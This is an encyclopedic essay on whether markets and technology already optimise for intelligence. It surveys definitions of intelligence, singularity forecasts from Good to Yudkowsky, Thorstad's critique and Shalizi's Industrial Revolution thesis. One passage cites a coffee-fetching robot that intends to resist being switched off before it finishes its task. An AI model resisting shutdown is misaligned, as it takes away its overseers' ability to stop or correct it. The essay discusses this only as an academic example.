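# Whether economic and technological incentives already optimise for intelligence

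## What would it mean for an economy to optimise for intelligence?

Those who say that economic and technological incentives already optimise for intelligence mean that markets, firms, states and technology together keep raising intelligence, in machines if not in people, whether or not anyone planned it. Some add that the technological singularity, a period in which technical progress becomes so fast that earlier models of the future fail, has already begun. The classic forecasts, by I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, put that period in the future and tied it to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, while the philosopher Nick Land attributes the drive towards greater intelligence to capitalism as a whole. Opponents answer that the economy rewards profit, low cost and attention, and that intelligence is one input among many.

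Much of this dispute would remain even if the parties agreed on the facts, because they use the word "intelligence" for different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that generative AI models already amount to artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with the breadth of human ability) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on psychologists' profiles of mental ability, position on a ladder of capability levels, or efficiency of learning. It remained undecided under economic definitions, for lack of figures on how much labour the systems replace. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight, but scoring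 alone would not easily explain how much they differ. The choice of definition also has financial consequences. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition determines when a company can announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence.

People also disagree because it is easy to ascribe an aim to a system. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it pursued a goal, and needs a further principle to decide which of those descriptions are meaningful. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a positive finding shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Economic growth over the last century produced more patents, carbon dioxide, chickens and computing power, and an observer could name any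 of these as the economy's goal. Anyone who picks intelligence should therefore say in advance what evidence would show that choice to be wrong.

### What counts as intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions that psychologists had given and looked for what they had in common. They found an individual dealing with an environment, a goal that the definitions leave open, and a stress on learning that makes sense only if the environment can bring surprises. Intelligence, they concluded, is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is a weighted sum:

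Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ runs over all computable environments, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one whose description is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The definition measures how much the agent achieves and how widely, regardless of how it acquired the ability. Below, "intelligence" means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of situation, except where the text notes another sense.

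Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a system's intelligence depends on how it acquired its skill. A developer can produce skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. For example, a table that stored enough game positions, each with a good move, could play any video game well by looking up the stored position nearest to the current one, but it would be useless for anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks, after allowing for prior knowledge, amount of practice and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Of two systems with the same starting knowledge and the same practice, the more intelligent is the one that ends up more skilled. Pei Wang's definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses alongside Legg and Hutter's, also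 emphasises limits. It treats intelligence as the capacity to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources, as firms ordinarily have to.

Many people use "intelligence" to mean scores on tests. Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 from thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, and the psychologist Edwin Boring later defined intelligence as whatever such tests measure. Legg and Hutter defend the scores as stable and as good predictors of school performance. But an IQ shows where a person stands within a population. Testers rescale the results so that the average is 100, so a whole society could become cleverer without any change in its average IQ, unless somebody kept the old scale. Most tests also measure what a person can do on the day, not how fast they learn. Many benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which developers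 compare AI systems, have the same limitation. A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that people reward in place of the thing they want.

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, shows how much these measures can differ. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Its skill at one task had improved enormously, but the range of situations it could handle had grown very little, and because it had needed so much practice, its intelligence in Chollet's sense had hardly increased. Later systems differ in the same way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzle benchmarks that Chollet began, reports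 efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold between systems of similar accuracy. Buyers who look only at accuracy could be paying for gains in skill or in efficiency.

An economy can become able to do more without becoming more intelligent. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) separates intelligence (I) from knowledge (K) and from control (C), meaning the actions open to an agent, and writes an agent's impact on the world as IKC + KC + C. Intelligence appears only in the first term, where it has no effect without both knowledge and control. The other two terms don't depend on intelligence, so a firm with a good manual and a large fleet can do a great deal with little thought. Luuk offers the formula as a schematic, and its equal weights are no basis for calculation, but it gives a reason not to infer intelligence from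 output.

Chollet remarks that markets and companies fit the accepted definitions of intelligence, and that the only reason people don't call them intelligent is that they aren't human-like enough. If this is right, a market could be intelligent, in that it finds workable prices under all sorts of conditions, without making anything else more intelligent.

### Optimisation without a mind

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without the person with an aim that the word usually suggests. A system is optimising if it tends to move from any state in which it might start to a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way. Flint calls the full set of starting states the basin of attraction. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems call such a target an attractor.

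Flint's plainest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0, works out which direction reduces the error, takes a small step and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still reaches the same number by a different route. A tree cut at the base similarly sends up a new trunk, without a program or a planner. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify as an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because although it can follow a regular orbit for years, after a nudge it stays in its new one. A steady trend, such as growth in computing power, is therefore not enough to show optimisation.

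Unlike a tree, an economy has no full-grown size. Flint meets the same difficulty with a person who works to make money, because a bank balance has no upper limit and the process has a direction but no endpoint. Intelligence has no obvious upper limit either. Optimisation here therefore means a process that moves a system towards a target and returns it to that course after a disturbance, whether or not anyone intends the target. Flint also considers Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether the person's liver optimises income, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint replies that the question applies to the whole system and not to each organ that keeps it running. An economy would also collapse without intelligence, but that dependence does not show which direction the economy is moving in.

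Economists already have another candidate for what the economy optimises, which is consumption weighted by price. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) restates a result of the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich that free markets full of profit-seekers are essentially equivalent to a central optimisation of production with this target. On that account, intelligence matters to the extent that it makes consumption cheaper or that people want to buy it for itself.

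### Incentives, selection and by-products

An incentive is a reward for an action, offered to someone who can choose. An incentive to build intelligent machines does not guarantee that they will be built, because it may be weak or a stronger incentive may oppose it. Selection changes a population because some variants survive or spread better than others, and this can happen without anyone choosing.

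*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* it, which are easy to confuse. Selection for a trait means that having the trait causes survival. Selection of a trait means only that those who have it do better on average, whatever the cause. Sober's example is a sorting toy with round holes. All the round marbles in the batch happen to be red, so only red marbles fall through, but they fall through because they are round. Similarly, if profitable firms turn out to employ cleverer people, the employees' cleverness may have produced the profits, or the firms may have used their profits to hire cleverer people.

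Where somebody does choose, a different check applies. A delivery firm buys route-planning software because it saves fuel, and would drop the software if fuel were free. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of "if" to define intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended the payment but not the damage to the car, because he would have left the garage standing if he were going to get the money anyway, but would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

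The same is true of the delivery firm. If it were guaranteed the fuel savings anyway, it would cancel its order for the software. But if it were guaranteed only that the world's planning software would improve at the same pace whatever it did, it would still buy, because it would still have fuel to save. The firm's aim is to save fuel, and the software is a means to that. If thousands of such purchases lead software makers to build more intelligent machines, that general rise is a by-product for the buyers. Actual firms would also care about drivers' hours and late parcels, and the definition allows for several reasons that are sufficient only together.

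Ward and colleagues, however, count means as intended too. Their coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans and even to resist being switched off before it has finished. Something that serves as a means to nearly every end might attract effort as steadily as an end does. Someone who believes the economy aims at intelligence can argue that fuel may be free one day, but some other problem will then require planning. A sceptic can reply that a means lasts only while it is the cheapest one available. The two should expect different outcomes when a cheaper substitute for intelligence appears, so this part of their disagreement can be tested by observation.

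### The narrow, broad and strong claims

The narrow claim is that the AI industry's incentives now steadily increase the capability of machines. It concerns one industry in one period, and it can be true even if nobody involved cares about intelligence for its own sake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes one way this could happen. As AI systems become able to do more cognitive work, competition pushes firms to adopt them and hand decisions over to them, and investors have reason to move capital into businesses that can grow without hiring.

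The broad claim is that competition across the whole economy selects for intelligence in people, firms and machines. This extends the narrow claim from AI laboratories to businesses such as bakeries and shipping lines. Unlike the narrow claim, it also requires selection *for* intelligence in Sober's sense, meaning that intelligence itself must cause competitive success. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people have less reason to train anyone for a task they expect machines to take over. Machines would then gain capability in the same trades where human skill was declining.

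The strong claim is that the economic and technological system as a whole is optimising for growing intelligence, and that a singularity is therefore already in progress. For this to be true, intelligence must be more than a by-product or a temporary convenience, and its growth must be self-reinforcing. The broad claim implies neither condition, since an economy could reward clever people and firms at a steady pace for centuries, purely for the sake of consumption. The strong claim is less demanding in one respect, because it could still be true if human skill declined, provided machines or institutions more than made up for the loss.

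### Four tests

The four tests below are this reference's own criteria.

| Test | Narrow claim | Broad claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction: does intelligence itself earn the reward? | For: at equal price and convenience, buyers and investors pay more for more capable AI. Against: a fixed level contents them. | For: intelligence causes success in many industries. Against: size, luck or position explains the success. | For: the reward remains when its usual benefits are available by other means. Against: intelligence goes the way of the route planner. |
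| Priority: does it win when it conflicts with other aims? | For: developers give up profit or ease for capability. Against: they cut capability work whenever margins tighten. | For: firms that reason better beat firms that are only cheaper or larger. Against: simplified work wins wherever it costs less. | For: intelligence wins most conflicts across the system. Against: it regularly gives way to profit, consumption or state power. |
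| Feedback: do gains speed further gains? | Not required. Strong feedback would help; weak feedback does no harm if money keeps coming from outside. | Not required. Selection can work at a constant pace. | Required. For: growth accelerates by itself. Against: each gain makes the next one slower to reach. |
| Persistence: does it continue when obstructed? | For: capability regains its trend after a funding slump or a shortage of chips. Against: the climb ends with one source of support. | For: selection for intelligence returns after rules or monopolies suppress it. Against: protected firms stay dull and prosper. | For: money, people and computing find a way round obstacles. Against: an obstacle lowers the path for good. |

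The main risk in the direction test is mistaking a proxy for intelligence. A bonus for benchmark scores or revenue rewards those things, and it favours intelligence only as long as they rise with it. The priority test works only when aims conflict. If the most capable product is also the most profitable, a company's decision to build it doesn't show whether the company would choose capability over profit.

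Feedback can be measured by its elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of progress caused by a one per cent rise in the level already reached. Suppose the level doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, yearly progress grows by only about 41 per cent, so percentage growth slows down. With an elasticity of one, yearly progress also doubles and percentage growth stays constant, as with compound interest. With an elasticity of 1.5, yearly progress rises to 2.8 times its old value, and percentage growth accelerates by itself. An elasticity well above one would favour the strong claim, and a figure well below one would count against it. If the elasticity is close to one, growth could still be very fast, and the disagreement would be about how fast it must be to count as a singularity.

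Persistence is the test closest to Flint's definition, and an economy that failed it would not be optimising for intelligence, however well it did on the other tests. The size of the obstacle matters, because an optimising system recovers only from disturbances that leave it within its basin of attraction. If a war destroyed most of the world's chip factories and progress stopped, that would show only that the war had pushed the economy outside the basin. If a modest tax on chips permanently slowed progress, and no money or talent moved to make up the difference, the economy would have behaved like the satellite, which does not return to its original orbit after being disturbed.

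## What did the classic accounts of the singularity predict?

Writers have used "singularity" in several senses, so whether one is already in progress can depend on which sense is meant. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching a singularity in human history. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term its present use in 1983. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a loose sense, in which technology changes ever faster with unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He prefers a moderate sense, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn.

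According to Chalmers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, divided the field into three schools in 2007. The inventor Ray Kurzweil represents "accelerating change", Vinge represents the "event horizon" beyond which nobody can see, and the statistician I. J. Good represents the "intelligence explosion". These ideas do not fit together easily. Kurzweil dates future events by extending trend curves, which makes little sense if Vinge is right that forecasts will fail. Good describes a single mechanism that could work even if technology in general advanced slowly.

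### Good: machines that design machines

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

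Good also thought that the economy could gain enormously from an ultraintelligent machine but would be slow to fund it. Some people saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person, since it is easier to have children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but guessed that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He measured its value against an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. The machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although Good was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. Simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, but he doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine existed. He hoped that impressive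 work by people and computers in close partnership would bring in large grants by about 1980.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978 as the date and expected "explosive" development, meaning progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He also considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling, and thought it probably did not. If it did, computers would be extremely useful for finding information and translating languages, but their work would look uninspired beside that of gifted people. Both his dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his timing more than his mechanism, since the mechanism was to start only once the machine existed.

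### Vinge: minds greater than human

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four ways the singularity could begin. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman themselves, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030.

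Vinge explained the expected acceleration by comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests designs in the world, one generation at a time, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would make a comparable leap, and it could produce an even more intelligent mind in less time. Vinge called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so even a very long economic boom would not count without it. In that case, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

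Competition matters more in Vinge's account than in Good's. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a country which bans it ensures that someone else gets it first. He therefore expected the process to continue even if some countries obstructed it. But the competitors in his argument want the advantage, and superhuman intelligence results from their pursuit of it. His argument supports the narrow claim, that incentives push machine capability upward, better than it supports the strong claim that the whole system is directed towards intelligence.

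Vinge expected several symptoms as the singularity approached: automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, technological unemployment would finally arrive, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. All of the symptoms could also appear in an economy with good software and no superhuman mind in prospect, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

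### Kurzweil: accelerating returns

In Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the process can start without a special machine. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so capability grows exponentially, and over long periods the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil traces this pattern back through human history to biological evolution and names market competition as the main force behind it today. He predicts the singularity for about 2045 and, according to Chalmers, human-level AI for 2030.

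Of the classic accounts, Kurzweil's comes closest to the idea that the whole economic and technological system is already heading towards a singularity, but it also depends most on which data are chosen. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls Kurzweil a master of producing exponential and even steeper plots, but repeats the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's warning about how authors select the points. Anyone listing milestones will tend to remember more of the recent ones, which is enough to make history appear to speed up. Chalmers thinks the history of AI shows that software is the main bottleneck, so a hardware curve is a poor guide to when intelligent machines will arrive. Even a well-measured curve would not show that the trend recovers from disturbances, as it would if the system were optimising.

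### Chalmers: the proportionality thesis

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each premise assumes no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a deliberate ban or a lack of interest in continuing. For Chalmers, "before long" could mean within centuries and "soon" within decades.

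The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can build a successor that is at least 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on. Chalmers names several ways this could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, with a gain of 10 per cent leading to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. The series then never stops, but the total gain is only about 21 per cent.

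Chalmers can restate the argument without the word "intelligence", so it survives doubts about whether intelligence is one thing. The argument needs some capacity that helps produce systems with more of that same capacity, such as programming ability, and a link between it and other capacities that people care about. The link may be weak. Chalmers finds an explosion in the capacity to do science more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy. In an economy, software that writes better software could therefore improve very fast while other kinds of competence, such as judging whom to trust, hardly improved.

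### The growth equation

One equation covers the shapes that growth takes in these accounts:

dI/dt = k · I^p

The level of intelligence is I, its rise per year is dI/dt, k sets the pace and p is the feedback elasticity. Suppose I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so growth begins at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of p.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
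| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With p at 0.5, the level keeps rising, but the growth rate falls to 5 per cent a year by year 20. With p at 1, the growth rate stays at 10 per cent a year, and the level eventually exceeds any given number but is finite on every date. The curve reaches infinity on a definite date only when p is above 1, and this is what mathematicians mean by a singularity. With the starting values used here, that date is 1/(k(p − 1)) years away, so p = 1.1 would postpone it to year 100. No physical quantity can become infinite, so when a real process resembles this curve, the equation must fail before the date it predicts.

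The proportionality thesis alone gives p = 1 if each generation of machines takes the same time to design the next. A singularity in the strict sense also requires that each generation take less time than the one before. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on the new computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

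The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate of progress as the design effort applied to a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) works through the consequences. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get a singularity, Bostrom assumes that improvement becomes easier as the system becomes more intelligent, with recalcitrance falling as 1/I. The rate of progress is then proportional to I², so p equals 2.

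All of this depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that his argument would fail on a different scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose score, I, rises steadily to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. There is no explosion on that scale, but if the score is rewritten as 1/(1 − I), the same program's intelligence goes to infinity when its play becomes perfect. The Legg–Hutter measure, which formalises the definition of intelligence used here, also runs from 0 to 1, so it rules out a singularity in the strict sense. Anyone who reports an elasticity above one should therefore state the units and explain why a doubling matters.

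### An intelligence explosion is not an economic speed-up

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, warns against confusing Good's thesis with a general acceleration of the economy. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, cheap computer copies of human brains make the world economy double within months, but no mind in the model is more intelligent than a human. Conversely, a single system could improve itself greatly before economic statistics showed any change.

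Yudkowsky borrows a quantity from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If it is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in 1942, it was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a bomb it may be about 2.3. He applies the idea to the returns a mind gets from working on better minds. Returns below one give a "fizzle", in which better AI is possible but not worth the investment, and life goes on much as before. Returns slightly above one give a "combustion", in which AI gradually takes over more of the economy's mental work and growth shifts smoothly to a faster rate. Returns far above one give the explosion. This threshold is different from the one for p. A reaction with a constant factor of 2.3 grows exponentially, with p equal to one, so an explosion in Yudkowsky's sense can be extremely fast without being a mathematical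 singularity.

As evidence for combustion, Yudkowsky cites the world economy, which is full of clever people reinvesting what they discover and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. His argument for an explosion is that those people could never reinvest in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all brought gains without making anyone's neurons faster, whereas a program could put its gains straight into better code or more computers. The comparison with uranium also fails to capture persistence. An agent trying to grow will look for a way round an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium does not push out a neutron-absorbing rod that someone has inserted.

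### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The published version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most thorough attack on the growth assumptions. In it, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but argues that no one has given good reason to expect accelerating growth from there until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Fast growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period when growth was accelerating, predicted an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion.

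Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but they had to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that the remaining ideas are harder to find whoever looks for them, so a machine would face the same problem. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers can't reduce a tenth of a program's running time, the program can run at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Chip factories and power supplies also take time to build, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms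 across.

Thorstad adds that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Transistor counts grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also finds little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had cited Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over the average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing designed no computers.

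In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed to work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In that work, growth accelerates towards infinity even though ideas become much harder to find, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and the proceeds can buy more AI workers. Bostrom's equation shows how this is possible. Suppose that each doubling of intelligence makes the next unit of progress 41 per cent harder but quadruples the research effort, because the machines are both better and more numerous. Yearly progress then rises 2.8 times, and p is 1.5. A commenter defending Thorstad answered that the paper never presented diminishing returns as decisive, and that economic growth is a different subject. Both points are fair, but whether progress speeds up or slows down on balance still has to be measured.

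Other commenters argued that an intelligent search works around bottlenecks. A laboratory that runs short of data can look for methods that need less of it, or use computing power to produce more. This argument works well when one input can replace another, but it is weak when the bottleneck is a factory that takes three years to build. The evidence from chess is also weaker than it looks, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

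Thorstad's case is strongest against anyone who extends a curve across many orders of magnitude. It does not rule out a few years of acceleration. But those years would not prove that the curve will continue, since population followed the forecast curve for decades before departing from it.

### Could a singularity begin without anyone noticing?

Hutter considers a society of people simulated on computers. If the computers speed up the people and their surroundings equally, the people notice nothing, because their thoughts keep pace with their clocks. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down. Outside observers can at first record events and replay them slowly, but later they cannot keep up. They may eventually see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from either inside or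 outside the computers.

In a real economy, by contrast, machines speed up but people do not, so people could notice if a design that used to take two years now took one. Another of Hutter's cases is closer to a market. If extra computing power is used to add more minds rather than to make them faster, no individual becomes more intelligent, but the society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter doubts that the society would keep getting more intelligent indefinitely as minds are added. He also suggests that we may already have passed the point of no return, because market forces are so hard to resist politically. That would make a singularity unavoidable, but it would not mean that one has begun.

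Kurzweil describes a steepening curve with no starting moment. Vinge's account has a starting moment, but people could miss it, especially if the superhuman mind is a network that includes its users. He thought the Internet might reach superhuman intelligence first, and that developers often do not recognise this kind of progress. Yudkowsky's combustion would also begin gradually, though he does not count it as an intelligence explosion. Good's account requires a definite event, the building of a machine that designs machines better than people do. Chalmers mostly follows Good, but admits that the border of AI+ may be blurred and that the cycle could in principle start with a system well below human level, if it could improve itself. Someone who believes that the singularity is already in progress can therefore appeal to Kurzweil or Vinge without naming a date, but to appeal to Good they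 would have to identify such a machine.

| Account | What starts it | What drives it | Part played by markets | Speed | What an observer would see at the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The first ultraintelligent machine | Machines designing better machines | Reluctant funders of a very valuable machine | Far faster than any science so far | One expensive machine that outdoes its designers |
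| Vinge | Any greater-than-human intelligence, including a network with its users | Faster thinking, and the creation of still better minds | Competition makes bans useless | Perhaps days or months | Automation of skilled work, then a surprise, even to the researchers |
| Kurzweil | Nothing in particular | Each technology supplies tools for the next | The main force behind present progress | Exponential or faster, over decades | Steady curves that steepen |
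| Chalmers | A machine more intelligent than any human | Proportionate gains in design ability | None needed, but a lack of interest could stop it | Within decades, possibly much faster | Each generation of machines designing a better one |
| Yudkowsky | An AI whose work on itself pays off many times over | Reinvestment in its own code and computing power | A place to buy computing power | Too fast to wait for new chip factories | One system improving rapidly, perhaps with no change in economic growth |
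| Hutter | The first superintelligences, though the point of no return may come earlier | More computing power, and competition for it | They make the process hard to stop | Infinite in finite time by definition, though physics probably prevents it | From inside, perhaps nothing; from outside, a speed-up that ends in noise |

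## Did the singularity already happen in the Industrial Revolution?

Some writers think the singularity has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that it was the Industrial Revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi called the argument a "semi-crank pet notion" and gave it only a few paragraphs, but several economists took it up.

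Shalizi lists six things that people expect of a future singularity and says each has already happened. Technology grew exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses could not forecast it far ahead. People's surroundings, ways of thinking and social organisation changed enormously, and the change was disorienting. Age-old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Shalizi gives no examples, but railways, the telegraph and factory work would fit.

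The last two items matter most here. Shalizi identifies the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private, as vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people, created in the nineteenth century. In his account, they treat people as expendable, including those who work in them, and have an implacable drive to draw in more and more of the world. He settles for "drive" because "purpose" and "agenda" sound too human, and adds that the systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", although they never stop calculating. The argument therefore doesn't support the view that markets maximise intelligence, because these systems could expand without becoming more intelligent.

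The nineteenth century qualifies as a singularity in the loose sense that Chalmers describes, but not in Vinge's, because nothing on the list requires a mind greater than a human one. The items have no thresholds either, so other centuries could meet several of them. Printing and container shipping, for example, overcame limits of space and time too. The list also gives no way to tell when the process stopped.

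### When would it have ended?

In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) uses Shalizi's idea to explain why economic history should come first in any account of modern times. Before about 1800, the economy changed so little in a century that a historian needed to look across perhaps 500 years to see a difference. From about 1750, the ways people made and used the necessities of life changed fast enough to drive the rest of history.

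DeLong's dates are looser than Shalizi's. The introduction to the reissued essay puts the singularity between 1776 and 1914, but the essay describes one stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and another from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns. DeLong also calls the new world only half-made, because in 2013 just a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with average incomes above $20,000.

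Figures for world output also fit badly with an end in 1918, because growth kept speeding up for decades afterwards. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of output took. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years, and the next took 100. The two after that, which ended in 1900 and 1940, took 40 years each. Output doubled again in 20 years by 1960 and in 15 by 1975, the fastest doubling so far. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

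Someone could reply that Shalizi was describing a change in how people live, which economic output doesn't measure well. The economist J. W. Mason takes this side in *The Singularity Is Over*, though he would replace Shalizi's term "self-regulating market system" with "capital". He adds that innovation was slower over the previous half-century than in any fifty years since the late 1700s. But he names no measure of innovation, and a reader pointed out that much of the world was still industrialising.

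Shalizi's position has since shifted. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell write that the singularity "began two centuries ago" and treat AI as another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution". On this view the singularity is still in progress, but Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets and bureaucracies have intentions, and they do not suggest that the process is directed towards intelligence.

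### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

Growth in the strict mathematical sense of a singularity has one famous historical example, the population model that Thorstad cites as a warning. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

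N is the number of people and t is the year. When t reaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the predicted population is infinite. Since 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, they announced doomsday for Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. For 1990, the formula gives 179 billion / (2026.87 − 1990)^0.99, or about 5.03 billion people. The actual population was 5.33 billion, so thirty years after publication the formula was only 6 per cent too low.

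On this curve, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In the earlier growth equation, the feedback elasticity p is about 2, so when the population doubles, the number of people added each year quadruples.

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains why population might have grown like this. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and technology improves twice as fast. Kremer also adopts Thomas Malthus's assumption that people multiply until technology can support no more of them at the usual income. If landowners receive a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. A larger population therefore improves technology faster, which makes the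 population grow faster, so its growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

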